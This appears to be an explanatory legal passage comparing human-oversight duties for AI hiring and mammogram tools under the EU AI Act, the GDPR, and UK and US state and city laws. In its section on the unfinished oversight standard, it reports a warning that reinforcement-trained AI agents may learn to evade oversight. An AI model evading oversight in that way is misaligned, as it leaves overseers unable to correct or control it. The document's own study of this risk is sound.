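In their questions about clause (c), Punzi and colleagues ask how the provider tells recruiters when the difference between two candidates' scores is not statistically significant. If the same CV can score anywhere from 67 to 73 depending on its layout, a list that places 71 above 69 is misleading, and the software should show the two as tied. They also warn that explanations from a third-party language model may be unreliable, so a recruiter who reads "limited leadership experience" beside a score cannot be sure that this lowered it.

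Clause (d) is hard to apply to tools like the one the municipality was considering, which let recruiters pick someone from further down the list but not correct a score. The clause joins its verbs with "or", so a provider could argue that being able to disregard the output is enough. That may be true for one applicant, but if the software has misread a date format and ranked thirty people too low, the recruiter needs to correct the dates and rank everyone again. Punzi and colleagues ask about this ability.

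They also ask what happens to the cases the software has already processed, which stopping it under clause (e) doesn't settle. If an employer discovers a fault and halts the tool, that protects later applicants, but the people already rejected are no better off unless someone goes back to their files.

The provider must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. It can easily predict that a busy recruiter will treat a score of 60 as a pass mark, even if its instructions call the score advisory. Punzi and colleagues propose that the provider match each such scenario with a specific oversight measure. In this case, the software could prevent the recruiter from sorting or hiding applicants by score until they have opened a few files scored below 60.

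### No general duty to approve each output

The Act requires case-by-case human confirmation only for remote biometric identification, for example when a camera system matches a face in a crowd to a photograph. Under Article 14(5), the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate there. The rules of Germany's screening programme, not the AI Act, require two radiologists to read each mammogram.

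Article 14 doesn't outright forbid an employer from letting its tool reject everyone who scores below 50 as soon as they apply, though data protection law may. The employer could argue that the recruiter can reverse any rejection by reopening the file. That is a reasonable argument if the software gives her a daily list of rejections with the reasons, but a very weak one if she has to guess whom it rejected. Article 14(3) also requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context, so the provider of a tool that rejects applicants by itself needs stronger measures than the provider of one that only ranks them.

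Article 14 doesn't set a minimum time per case or a share of errors that an overseer must catch. It also doesn't require the overseer to be someone other than the person who uses the tool every day. A small clinic or employer can therefore give both jobs to one person, which creates the conflict that Baum and Laux describe.

### Where responsibility can fall between provider and deployer

Article 26 tells the deployer what to do with the system that the provider has built:

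- Use it according to the provider's instructions.
- Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support.
- Monitor how it works. If it may present a risk, suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay.
- Keep the logs that it generates automatically, as far as the deployer controls them, normally for at least six months.

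The second duty matters most for human review. *EU AI Act human oversight*, a guide to the Act, points out that the 2021 proposal for the Act contained less on this subject.

The provider and the employer can each do their part on paper without making human review work in practice. Suppose the provider's instructions tell recruiters to compare every score with the applicant's CV, which takes two minutes per applicant. A recruiter with 400 applicants would need more than 13 hours but has only one afternoon. Most of the comparisons would never happen, even though the provider could produce its instructions and the employer could produce a training certificate.

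The Act gives a regulator some basis for objecting to both. Measures that a provider leaves to the deployer must be appropriate for the deployer to carry out, and thirteen hours of checking per vacancy probably isn't appropriate. The employer must also give its overseers "necessary support", which should include enough time, though the Act doesn't define the phrase.

#### Information that never reaches the overseer

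A recruiter can't explain a score if her employer doesn't understand it. The employer depends on the provider, the company that sells the ranking tool, and the provider may depend on the developer of a language model. Under the Act, that developer keeps its most detailed documentation for the EU's AI Office and national authorities, while companies that build on the model receive a shorter version. Punzi and colleagues find that the EU's voluntary code of practice for such models largely keeps this division. The provider must still show that the whole system complies.

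Article 25(4) is meant to fill the gap by requiring written agreements between these companies on information and technical access. It also encourages the AI Office to publish model terms for these agreements. Punzi and colleagues report that the Office has not yet done so. Such terms would help a small recruitment-software firm a good deal, because it has little bargaining power against a large model developer.

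The gap also affects what an overseer can notice. If the developer updates its model, applicants' scores may change even though neither the employer nor the ranking firm has changed anything, and the recruiter will still see a normal-looking list. Only a provider that reruns a fixed set of test CVs after each update is likely to catch the change.

#### Two overseers who rely on each other

Responsibility can also get lost inside the employer. Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into three layers:

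- Real-time oversight catches a bad output before it does harm.
- Systemic oversight looks for patterns across many cases.
- Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties.

The paper provides a template for describing each layer and tests it on four uses of AI, including hiring and head scans. Teams of co-authors filled it in on paper, so the exercise shows what the template can reveal, but not whether it prevents harm.

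The hiring example is a system that transcribes applicants' recorded interview answers and rates their fit from 0 to 100%. Poor sound causes transcription errors, which are worse for applicants whose first language isn't English and can lower their ratings. A hiring manager receives warnings about individual recordings, a technician watches a dashboard of accuracy and fairness measures, and compliance officers judge whether a reported problem counts as unfairness.

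Writing this down showed that two designated overseers could each leave a problem to the other. For example, the hiring manager might see a warning about one recording and assume that the technician is dealing with the transcription software, while the technician sees a normal average because only one recording in fifty is bad. The applicant would then get a low rating that both of them had some reason to question.

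The completed template only partly solves this, because it tells each overseer to intervene at their own discretion and sets no transcription error rate above which the hiring manager must ignore the rating. A rule such as "above 15%, watch the recording yourself" would make each overseer much less likely to wait for the other.

### What applicants and patients can find out

The protections in Articles 14 and 26(2) apply whether a system is high-risk as a regulated product or because Annex III lists its use. Three other protections apply only to Annex III uses, so they cover the ranking tool but not the mammogram reader.

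| Protection | Mammogram reader in a public hospital | Ranking tool at a private company | Ranking tool at a public hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software designed for oversight (Article 14) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Competent overseers with authority and support (Article 26(2)) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notice that the deployer is using the system (Article 26(11)) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation on request (Article 86) | No | Yes | Yes |
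| Assessment of the effect on fundamental rights (Article 27) | No | Usually not | Yes |

Under this Act, a hospital could therefore owe an explanation to a nurse it didn't hire but not to a woman whose cancer it missed. The same woman would have a right to an explanation if a triage tool in the emergency department placed her last in the queue, because Annex III lists emergency triage.

Excluding medical devices from the notice requirement makes some sense, because a patient already has a doctor who owes her a duty of care and can explain the diagnosis, and medical law gives her other rights to information. But a doctor may not think to mention that software cleared the scan. If the requirement covered medical devices, a screening programme would need to add only about one sentence to its invitation letter.

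#### An explanation for applicant 212

Article 86 gives a person the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of a deployer's decision if the decision is based on the output of an Annex III system and significantly affects her in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision. A rejected job applicant would often qualify, although courts have yet to settle how much a decision must rely on the system's output for the right to apply.

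An honest explanation for applicant 212 might be that the software ranked her 212th of 400, mainly because it found no experience of payroll software, and that the recruiter stopped reading at number 40. This would tell her more than rejected applicants normally learn. If her CV does mention payroll software, she has also found an error that the employer would probably never have noticed and that may affect other people. Requests for explanations could therefore supply some of the feedback that hiring lacks.

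Article 86 gives her a right to an explanation, but not to a second review or a new decision. She has to ask for the explanation, so the notice under Article 26(11) is important. The employer can give it only if it has kept her rank and the main reasons for it, and storing only the names of the people it interviewed is not enough.

#### Who has to assess the impact in advance

Article 27 requires certain deployers to assess, before first using a system, how it could affect people's fundamental rights. The assessment must describe who could suffer harm, how human oversight will work, and what the deployer will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain.

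The duty covers public bodies and private organisations that provide public services, which can include private hospitals and schools. It also covers anyone who uses AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life or health insurance. A commercial bank must therefore assess its loan-scoring tool but, like most private employers, can use AI to rank job applicants without an assessment.

This is unfortunate because the assessment is the only document in which a deployer must set out its plan for human review before anyone's application is at stake. The municipality that was considering a recruitment tool would have had to explain what its recruiters could still check once software had replaced the video interviews, but a retailer that receives fifty times as many applications would not. The retailer would still have to appoint overseers under Article 26, and would find it hard to do that well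 without asking the same questions.

### A working procedure for each example

The Act leaves the details to providers and deployers. The procedures below are one way to carry out the duties. They draw on the layers in Gaube and colleagues' template and the questions from Punzi and colleagues. The Act doesn't prescribe the numbers used in these procedures.

| | Ranking tool | Mammogram tool |
|---|---|---|
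| Who reviews | The recruiter reviews individual cases. A colleague who isn't filling the vacancy reviews patterns, and either can halt the tool | The reading radiologist reviews individual cases. A senior radiologist and a safety officer review patterns, and any of them can halt the tool |
| What they see | The CV beside the extracted facts, with missing information marked "unknown", and a warning when the software could not read a file properly | The images first, then any alert with the suspect region marked, and a message if the software did not analyse the scan |
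| When they must look | Before rejections go out, for every file with a warning. For one vacancy in ten, at 50 unread files as well | At every scan. At overall figures each week, and after every software update or change of X-ray machine |
| What the system logs | Score, rank, software version, whether anyone opened the file, overrides and reasons | The radiologist's first opinion, the alert, her final decision and the software version. Staff add later cancers |
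| What triggers a halt | A model update that nobody has tested, a jump in unreadable files, or far more qualified people than usual in the unread sample | An unusual number of alerts, a cluster of missed cancers, or scans that never reach the software |
| What happens next | Staff hold unsent rejections and re-examine those sent since the last good check | The programme returns to double reading and re-reads the affected scans |

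#### The cost in hiring

This procedure takes far less time than reading everything. If the software flags 20 of 400 CVs as hard to read and each takes three minutes, the recruiter needs an hour. For one vacancy in ten, she also reads 50 unread files, which takes two and a half hours, or an average of 15 minutes per vacancy. The total is about an hour and a quarter per vacancy, compared with 18 hours to read all 360 CVs that she would otherwise leave unopened.

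The colleague's independence matters more than her seniority, because someone with no vacancy to fill has less reason to explain away a strange pattern. The log should also identify the applicants who ranked just below the point where the recruiter stopped, because a small scoring error is most likely to have changed the outcome for them. Punzi and colleagues similarly ask whether providers record borderline cases. They also ask what the log must contain after a halt to prove that the employer acted without undue delay, such as the time between the first warning and the suspension.

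#### Silence as a warning in the clinic

In Gaube and colleagues' example of a tool for head scans, senior staff review alert rates, clusters of overrides and processing times every week or month, and again after an incident or update. The alert rate could also be useful for mammograms. In the German figures, alerts appeared in about 0.86% of examinations, so a site that reads 1,000 examinations a week with the software should expect about nine.

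If alerts occur independently at this rate, a week without any would happen by chance about once in 5,000 weeks. A safety officer who sees no alerts should therefore suspect a fault, such as images no longer reaching the software. The radiologists might not notice the fault, because they also see no alert when a scan doesn't need one. Twenty alerts in a week would also be very unlikely by chance, but might have a harmless cause, such as a new radiologist who at first dismisses more findings and so triggers more alerts.

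#### A stop button needs spare staff

Gaube and colleagues distinguish between whether an overseer is able to intervene and whether intervening is feasible at the time. Halting a mammogram tool is easy if two radiologists still read every scan. In the Swedish trial, however, most scans had a single reader. If a programme that worked this way halted its tool and had to return to double reading, the same radiologists would immediately have to do about 80% more readings.

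If the programme has used the savings to reduce its staff and then stops trusting the software, it can press the stop button only by making women wait weeks for their results. A hospital should therefore arrange cover before it introduces the software, perhaps through an agreement with neighbouring programmes, and practise returning to double reading at least once. An employer has an easier fallback because it can usually delay filling a vacancy for a week.

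### The unfinished standard for oversight

A harmonised standard for human oversight would clarify what Article 14 requires of providers, but none exists yet. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that the draft standard, prEN 18229-1, covers logging, transparency and human oversight, the subjects of Articles 12 to 14. In early 2026 it was still a confidential working draft that had not reached public enquiry, the stage at which outsiders can comment.

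The standards bodies aimed to finish the set in the last quarter of 2026. They allowed six of the most delayed drafts to skip a final vote if the enquiry went well. The oversight standard was still in development in October, so a provider designing a ranking tool now has to interpret Article 14 for itself.

The uncertainty is greater for AI agents. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour changes during use in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. They also warn that an agent trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for results, may learn to evade oversight. They advise providers to begin with a complete inventory of the agent's outside actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. For a recruiting agent, that would include every calendar it can edit and every address it can write to, because an overseer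 can't limit actions she doesn't know the agent can take.

### Can anyone measure effective oversight?

Article 14 sets no numerical standard for "effectively." Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, argues that this makes the article very hard to enforce. The law requires a reviewer to be capable of effective oversight, but a regulator mostly sees whether the employer appointed and trained someone. The output doesn't show whether that person would have overridden a bad score. Bauer adds that the capability declines when the software is good, which is also when nobody is likely to notice.

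He cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians read knee scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. Errors like these could still happen with qualified staff and a working override button, which would satisfy many inspectors. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, proposes contracts in which providers promise to pay if their human backup fails. His argument rests on a mathematical model of how large a penalty courts would enforce, and he knows of no court that has yet recognised the kind of interest it depends on.

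A count of the Act's requirements gives the objection some support. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) divides Articles 9 to 15 into 87 requirements, which four AI specialists classified. Only a minority directly addressed a risk specific to AI, and most called for a process or a document. Product-safety laws commonly work this way, and good records help people find faults. But a provider can complete much of the paperwork without learning how many errors its customers' staff catch.

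Defenders of the current wording can reply that no single measure would suit every high-risk system. Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding forms of effective oversight:

- In a handover, a person takes over when the software fails or reaches its limits.
- In error detection, she finds wrong outputs and corrects them.
- In synergy, she and the software together do better than either alone.

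An eye-screening tool that issues its own results mostly needs a reliable way to hand blurred photographs to a person, while a mammogram tool with a radiologist at every scan needs a way to catch errors. A detailed rule in the Act, such as one requiring two readers for every scan, would also have stopped European programmes from adopting the Swedish arrangement, which found more cancers with far fewer readings. In hiring, people often disagree about which applicant is best, so a legal minimum for "errors caught" would lead to arguments about what counts as an error.

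The law can reasonably avoid one fixed target for this reason, but organisations still need a target. Gaube and colleagues, who define effectiveness as a reduction in the likelihood and severity of harm, acknowledge that compliance criteria are difficult to put into practice. A standard could still require a test without setting the pass mark. For example, a provider might have to state in its instructions that 20 recruiters, given four minutes per CV, caught 35 of 100 planted errors and wrongly changed 2% of correct scores. Employers could then compare products on these measures and repeat the test with their own staff. They would also know that the provider's result doesn't apply if their recruiters get only 24 seconds per CV.

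## Laws that depend on how much the human contributes

An employer in the EU that lets software reject everyone who scores below 50 may comply with Article 14 of the AI Act and still break the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. A ranking tool stays in the AI Act's high-risk category even if a person reviews its output. But under the GDPR and several newer laws in Britain and the United States, an employer's duties depend on how much a person contributes to the decision. The narrowest of these laws apply only when software decides alone, and the broadest apply whenever the software has a real effect on the outcome.

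### Solely automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without any human intervention as an example. The right works as a ban, so an employer can break the law even if no applicant objects.

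An organisation may automate the decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

Employers will find these exceptions hard to use. Someone who needs a job can't easily refuse consent. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, revised in 2018, accept that automated shortlisting may be necessary when a vacancy attracts tens of thousands of applications, but 400 applications is far fewer.

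The rules are stricter for health data. A screening programme that let software clear mammograms without a radiologist would need each woman's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. This assumes that an all-clear counts as a significant decision, as it surely would for a woman whose tumour the software missed.

#### When the score is the decision

The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) better known as SCHUFA. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay a loan and gives the scores to banks. A lender turned down a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency for her data. It told her her score and roughly how it was calculated, but kept the weighting secret and said that its clients made the decisions. Workday makes much the same argument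 in the Mobley case.

The EU court rejected this argument. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The EU court held that if a bank draws strongly on a score in this way, calculating the score is already an automated decision. Otherwise, OQ would have no right to an explanation from anyone able to give one, because SCHUFA could say that it hadn't made the decision, and the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

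Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the result depends on the finding about "almost all cases". That finding is harder to apply to hiring, because employers reject almost all applicants. If a recruiter invites 8 of 400 applicants, 98% are rejected, including nearly everyone with a low score, even if she never looks at the scores. Comparing invitation rates at different ranks is more informative. If she read only the 40 highest-ranked CVs and invited 8 of those applicants, but none of the 360 ranked below them, applicant 212 could argue that his rank decided the outcome.

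The employer could reply that the tool only ranked the CVs and that the recruiter chose where to stop. SCHUFA weakens this reply, because the court refused to treat a decisive score as mere preparation. But the case concerned a credit score from a separate company. The judgment may apply less directly to an employer that built its own tool and could explain the scores, because this would not leave the same gap in protection.

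#### Human review that changes nothing

Dutch courts have considered the opposite situation, in which a company says its staff did review the decision. Uber had deactivated four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Its software detected suspicious activity, and two employees then had to agree before Uber closed an account. According to the law firm De Clercq, a lower court accepted this as meaningful human intervention.

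On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in three of the four cases. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* explains that Uber's internal rules required the employees to look at facts beyond the software's output. But Uber didn't show how the employees had influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers. Uber had interviewed the fourth driver before closing his account, which made real human involvement plausible. According to Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions, the court considered the other reviews "only a symbolic act".

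Uber's written procedure was stricter than most recruitment procedures because two people had to agree and were instructed to look for other evidence. It failed because Uber couldn't show what those people had contributed. A recruiter who clicks "approve" on 360 rejections would have even less evidence of a human contribution.

The same court also ruled on Ola, another ride-hailing company. In 2021 a lower court had found that Ola used automated decisions to deduct money from drivers' pay. The drivers' lawyer told the UK Human Rights Blog (2021) that, to his knowledge, this was the first time a court had found workers subject to decisions covered by Article 22. In the 2023 appeals, the court extended this reasoning to several processes at the two companies, including ride allocation, pricing and fraud probability scores. It also granted most of the drivers' requests for information about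 the algorithms, according to *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023).

The Dutch data protection authority has since fined Uber nearly €825 million. *Automated decisions*, by CNIL, the French regulator that cooperated on the case, reports that the Dutch authority found no human intervention when Uber suspended drivers for suspected fraud or deactivated them for low ratings. Uber disputes part of this, saying it never automated permanent deactivations, according to a report on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's website.

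#### Article 22 and Article 14

Baum and Laux note that lawyers often treat Article 22 of the GDPR and Article 14 of the AI Act as if they required the same kind of human involvement. Article 22 is widely read as requiring a person to take part in the decision, whereas Article 14 requires someone who can correct the system.

An employer can therefore satisfy one without the other. If a recruiter reads every CV and makes up her own mind, no decision is solely automated, but the oversight may still be inadequate under Article 14 if nobody can detect that the tool marks down older applicants or stop it when it malfunctions. Having a specialist who checks the tool's results every week and can halt it at once would be good oversight, but the software could still reject an applicant without any person being involved in the decision.

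Article 14 applies only to high-risk AI systems, while Article 22 can apply to software that doesn't use AI, such as a simple rule that rejects anyone who ticks the wrong box on a form.

### Meaningful involvement in British law

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in UK law with Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied since February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

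This definition makes explicit what the Dutch court had to infer from the word "solely". It also fits the ranking tool, which profiles every applicant. The recruiter was meaningfully involved in the decisions about the forty people whose CVs she read, but she seems to have played no meaningful part in rejecting the rest.

The consequences are milder than in the EU. A British employer can generally automate significant decisions if it has a lawful basis for using the data, tells applicants about the decision, and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The old restrictions still largely apply to sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

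Britain's new, milder rule gives employers less reason to pretend that a person decided. A German employer that admits no one meaningfully reviewed a decision may be admitting that the decision was unlawful, whereas a British employer that admits the same mostly takes on duties to inform applicants and hear their objections. Privacy campaigners can reasonably argue that the rule will also lead to more automated rejections.

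### California's two thresholds

California's privacy regulations apply to technology that "replaces or substantially replaces" human decision-making. Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions, including hiring, must comply from 1 January 2027.

Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) explains that technology substantially replaces a human decision when a business uses its output without human involvement. For a person's involvement to count, she must:

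- know how to interpret the output,
- review and analyse it together with other relevant information, and
- have the authority to make or change the decision.

A recruiter who reads a CV, considers the score and can ignore it probably meets all three conditions for that applicant. She doesn't meet the second condition for an applicant whose file she never opened. A list of names and scores contains little to analyse besides the scores, which weakens the argument an employer might make that she analysed the ranking as a whole.

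If the rules apply, the business must give notice before it uses the tool, provide information about the tool on request and offer a way to opt out. Employers can limit the opt-out, for example by letting applicants appeal to a person with the power to overturn the decision.

#### Discipline and dismissal under SB 947

California's "No Robo Bosses Act", SB 947, takes effect on 1 July 2027. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader version in 2025 and signed this one on 30 September 2026. It covers discipline and dismissal but not hiring, so applicant 212 can't use it.

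The Act distinguishes two levels of reliance on automated systems, according to an article in the National Law Review. An employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If it relies primarily on one, a person must corroborate the decision, and the employer must tell the worker in writing that it used the system and that a person reviewed the result. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it.

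The Act doesn't define "primarily relies". It also lets the reviewer use the same data as the software, which can make the check circular. Suppose a warehouse system recommends dismissing a packer because his scanner was idle for two hours. A manager who looks only at the scanner log will see the same two idle hours. If she asks the packer, she may learn that the scanner was broken. The Act allows her to consult other evidence, such as personnel files and witness interviews, but doesn't always require it.

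Its rule on proof is stronger. Once someone shows that the employer used an automated system for the decision, the employer must prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules on review and notice, so the worker doesn't have to find out how long the manager spent on the case. The penalty is only $500 per violation, though public prosecutors can also seek punitive damages.

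### New York City and the weight of a score

New York City's Local Law 144 covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions in hiring and promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, according to Mondaq. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool.

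The city's rules interpret the threshold narrowly. A score meets it only if the employer relies on nothing else, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors. An employer is therefore covered if it gives 40% of the weight to the score and 30% each to experience and a work sample, but not if it weights all three equally, even though a low score could still lead it to reject someone.

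Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers, and found 18 published bias audits and 13 notices to candidates. Some of the other employers may have had no such tool, and others may have concluded that their recruiters gave enough weight to other factors to put the tools outside the law. An outsider can't tell these employers apart from those that ignored the law.

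The city agency responsible for enforcement also learned little, according to an audit the New York State Comptroller published in December 2025. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The agency had received only two complaints about such tools in about two years, which is unsurprising if candidates don't know that an employer is using one.

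### Connecticut and Colorado

#### Connecticut's disputed threshold

Connecticut's Public Act 26-15, signed in May 2026, covers technology used in hiring, promotion, discipline and dismissal. Its main duties for employers apply from October 2027. Since October 2026, an employer reporting a mass layoff has had to say whether AI or other technology contributed to it, according to the National Law Review (2026).

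Lawyers describe the Act's threshold differently. A Mondaq article written before the governor signed the Act quotes a definition covering output that affects the outcome and is more than a trivial factor in the decision. A later comparison in the National Law Review uses the phrase "substantial factor". Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner groups Connecticut with places that generally exclude tools whose results a person meaningfully reviews, which is hard to reconcile with the definition in the Mondaq article. On any of these readings, the Act probably covers a ranking that leaves 360 CVs unread. An employer whose recruiters read every CV should check the final text before assuming it is exempt.

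Employers must tell applicants in plain language about the tool, its purpose and the decision it will affect. Evidence of bias testing, or the lack of it, can matter if an applicant claims discrimination.

#### Colorado's shift from high-risk systems to influence

Colorado passed a law on high-risk AI systems in 2024, but it never took effect. It would have required employers to assess the risks of their systems and take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that many in the technology industry expected the law to drive companies away from the state. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026, the US Department of Justice joined the suit on xAI's side, and the state agreed not to enforce the law for the time being. The legislature replaced it in May.

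The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) notes that xAI's continuing lawsuit could delay it. The law applies when a tool's output "materially influences" an important decision about a person, meaning that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people.

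Human review doesn't take a tool outside the law. If a recruiter reads all 400 CVs and uses the scores to choose between close candidates, the scores still influence her choice. The employer then has to do three things:

1. Before using the tool, it must give applicants clear notice. A prominent public notice near the application form is enough.
2. Within 30 days of a rejection, it must explain the decision and the tool's role in plain language, and tell the applicant how to get more information.
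3. On request, it must let her correct wrong personal data and offer "meaningful human review and reconsideration", to the extent commercially reasonable.

The definition of meaningful human review is unusually specific. The reviewer must be trained for the task and have the authority to change the decision. They must also look at the available primary evidence, have enough information to understand the output, and not accept it by default. In hiring, the primary evidence would normally include the CV, so looking at the score again would not be enough.

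Applicant 212 would learn about the tool without having to ask, whereas under the EU AI Act he must request an explanation. He could have a wrong employment date corrected, but the law gives him no right to have the score changed. He would depend on the reviewer to take the corrected date into account.

The law excludes advertising, so it doesn't cover software that chooses who sees a job advert, which the EU treats as high-risk. It also excludes routine scheduling and tools that only organise or summarise information for a person to review. The exclusion for summaries could be a weak point, because a summary that omits an applicant's best job can hurt him as much as a low score. If the software chose what to leave out by judging his suitability, the employer should not be able to rely on the exclusion.

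The law generally exempts FDA-regulated devices and most decisions by hospitals, but it covers hospitals' hiring. A hospital would therefore have to give an explanation to a nurse it declined to hire but not to a patient undergoing screening, much as under the EU AI Act. It must still give patients a general notice that it uses advanced technologies.

The law also addresses vendor liability, the issue raised in Mobley. If a tool contributes to unlawful discrimination under state law, courts must divide the fault between its developer and the employer. The developer is liable only if the employer used the tool as intended, and neither can shift liability for its own discrimination to the other by contract.

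### The ranking tool under each law

The table is based on the original example, in which the recruiter reads 40 of 400 CVs and the software rejects the rest, and on an employer large enough for each law to apply. The last row covers California's civil rights regulations, in force since October 2025, which forbid discrimination through automated systems and apply even to a tool that only facilitates a decision.

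| Law | Is the tool covered? | Does human review change that? | When does review happen? | What can the applicant demand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Probably, for the 360 unread applications | Yes, if a person really decides | Before the decision. If an exception allows automation, usually afterwards on request | Human intervention, a chance to contest the decision, and information about the logic |
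| UK, Articles 22A–22D | Probably, for the same 360 | Yes, if her involvement is meaningful | Before the decision, or afterwards on request | Information, human intervention and a chance to contest the decision |
| California privacy regulations | Probably, for the same 360 | Yes, if it meets the three conditions | Before the decision, or on appeal if the employer offers one | Notice, information and sometimes an opt-out |
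| California SB 947 | No, it covers only discipline and dismissal | Not relevant to hiring | Before a dismissal takes effect | Nothing |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Probably, as rank alone excluded most people | Yes, if other factors weigh at least as much as the score | The law requires none | Notice, the audit summary and some information about the data |
| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | Probably | Disputed | The main duties concern notice | Notice and a description of the tool's use |
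| Colorado SB 26-189 | Yes | No | After a rejection, on request | An explanation, correction of data and, where reasonable, human review |
| California civil rights regulations | Yes | No | The rules require none | A remedy if she can prove discrimination |

Under the first three laws, people who apply for the same job can have different rights. Applicant 12 got a human decision because the recruiter opened his file, but applicant 212 probably didn't. Neither knows where the recruiter stopped reading, so neither can tell which rights he has.

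### Does a narrow threshold encourage token review?

A narrow threshold gives employers a strong financial reason to add a reviewer who does very little. If the recruiter spends two seconds approving each of the 360 rejections, she needs 12 minutes, whereas reading the CVs would take her 18 hours. An employer that could avoid its legal duties with the quick approvals would save almost the entire cost of a real review.

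Courts and legislators have recognised this problem, and two-second approvals should fail under the Uber judgment, the British definition and California's three conditions. But someone has to find out how the recruiter worked. Uber's drivers knew that they had lost their accounts and could go to court together, while a rejected applicant usually has only a rejection email. It would be sensible to extend SB 947's rule on proof to hiring, where it would help because the employer holds the records of what its staff did.

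A harder problem is review that is genuine but doesn't correct the AI's bias. Participants in the hiring experiment by Wilson, Sim and colleagues had the full CVs and could choose freely, but still reproduced the AI's moderate bias. A recruiter who worked this way might well satisfy California's three conditions. Her employer would then owe applicants no notice under the privacy regulations, even though the tool had largely determined her choices. Stricter rules against token review wouldn't fix this, because her review was genuine.

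Still, one advantage of a narrow threshold is that employers can escape the duties by having competent people make the decisions, and some will do that properly. Colorado's law offers no such incentive, since its duties are the same whether a recruiter studies every CV or none. A recruiter who records her choices before she sees the ranking, and doesn't change them afterwards, may be outside even Colorado's law, but then the employer has little reason to buy the tool.

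### Does a broad threshold burden useful tools?

Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner warns that Colorado's law may erase much of the time employers hope to save with screening tools. The notices should take little time because the software already stores each applicant's score and can put the main facts into a rejection email, although someone has to check that the explanation is accurate. Most of the added work comes from human review after a rejection.

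The cost of these reviews depends on how many rejected applicants ask for one. If a proper review takes ten minutes and 5% of the 392 rejected applicants ask, the employer needs a little over three hours per vacancy. About 108 people, more than a quarter of those rejected, would have to ask before the reviews took as long as reading all the unopened CVs. Reviews could be expensive for an employer with thousands of applicants even at 5%, but that employer could also argue that reviewing every request isn't commercially reasonable. The law doesn't define that phrase, so the attorney general's rules will matter a great deal. He published a draft in August 2026 and has to adopt final rules by 1 January.

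Late review also helps the applicant less. The employer has 30 days to send the explanation, and by the time a reviewer finds that applicant 212 was qualified, someone else may have the job. He can then get little more from reconsideration than a place on the list for the next vacancy. A company that refused someone a loan or a rented flat may still be able to offer one.

The duties in Colorado's law are light enough to justify a broad threshold. The legislature dropped the risk management programmes and annual impact assessments of the 2024 law, which would have been a heavy burden for a small firm that uses a ranking to choose between two similar candidates. It is reasonable to require firms to tell applicants about the tool and let them correct mistakes, especially as people often follow a tool's recommendations even when they are free to reject them. A complete ban on such tools would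 need a much narrower threshold.

Like New York's narrow law, a broad one can fail if nobody enforces it. Applicants can't sue under Colorado's new rules, though they can still bring discrimination claims. Only the attorney general can enforce the rules, and until 2030 he must generally give a company 60 days to correct a violation he thinks can be corrected. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for this work in the first financial year, assuming it would need two-fifths of one full-time employee.
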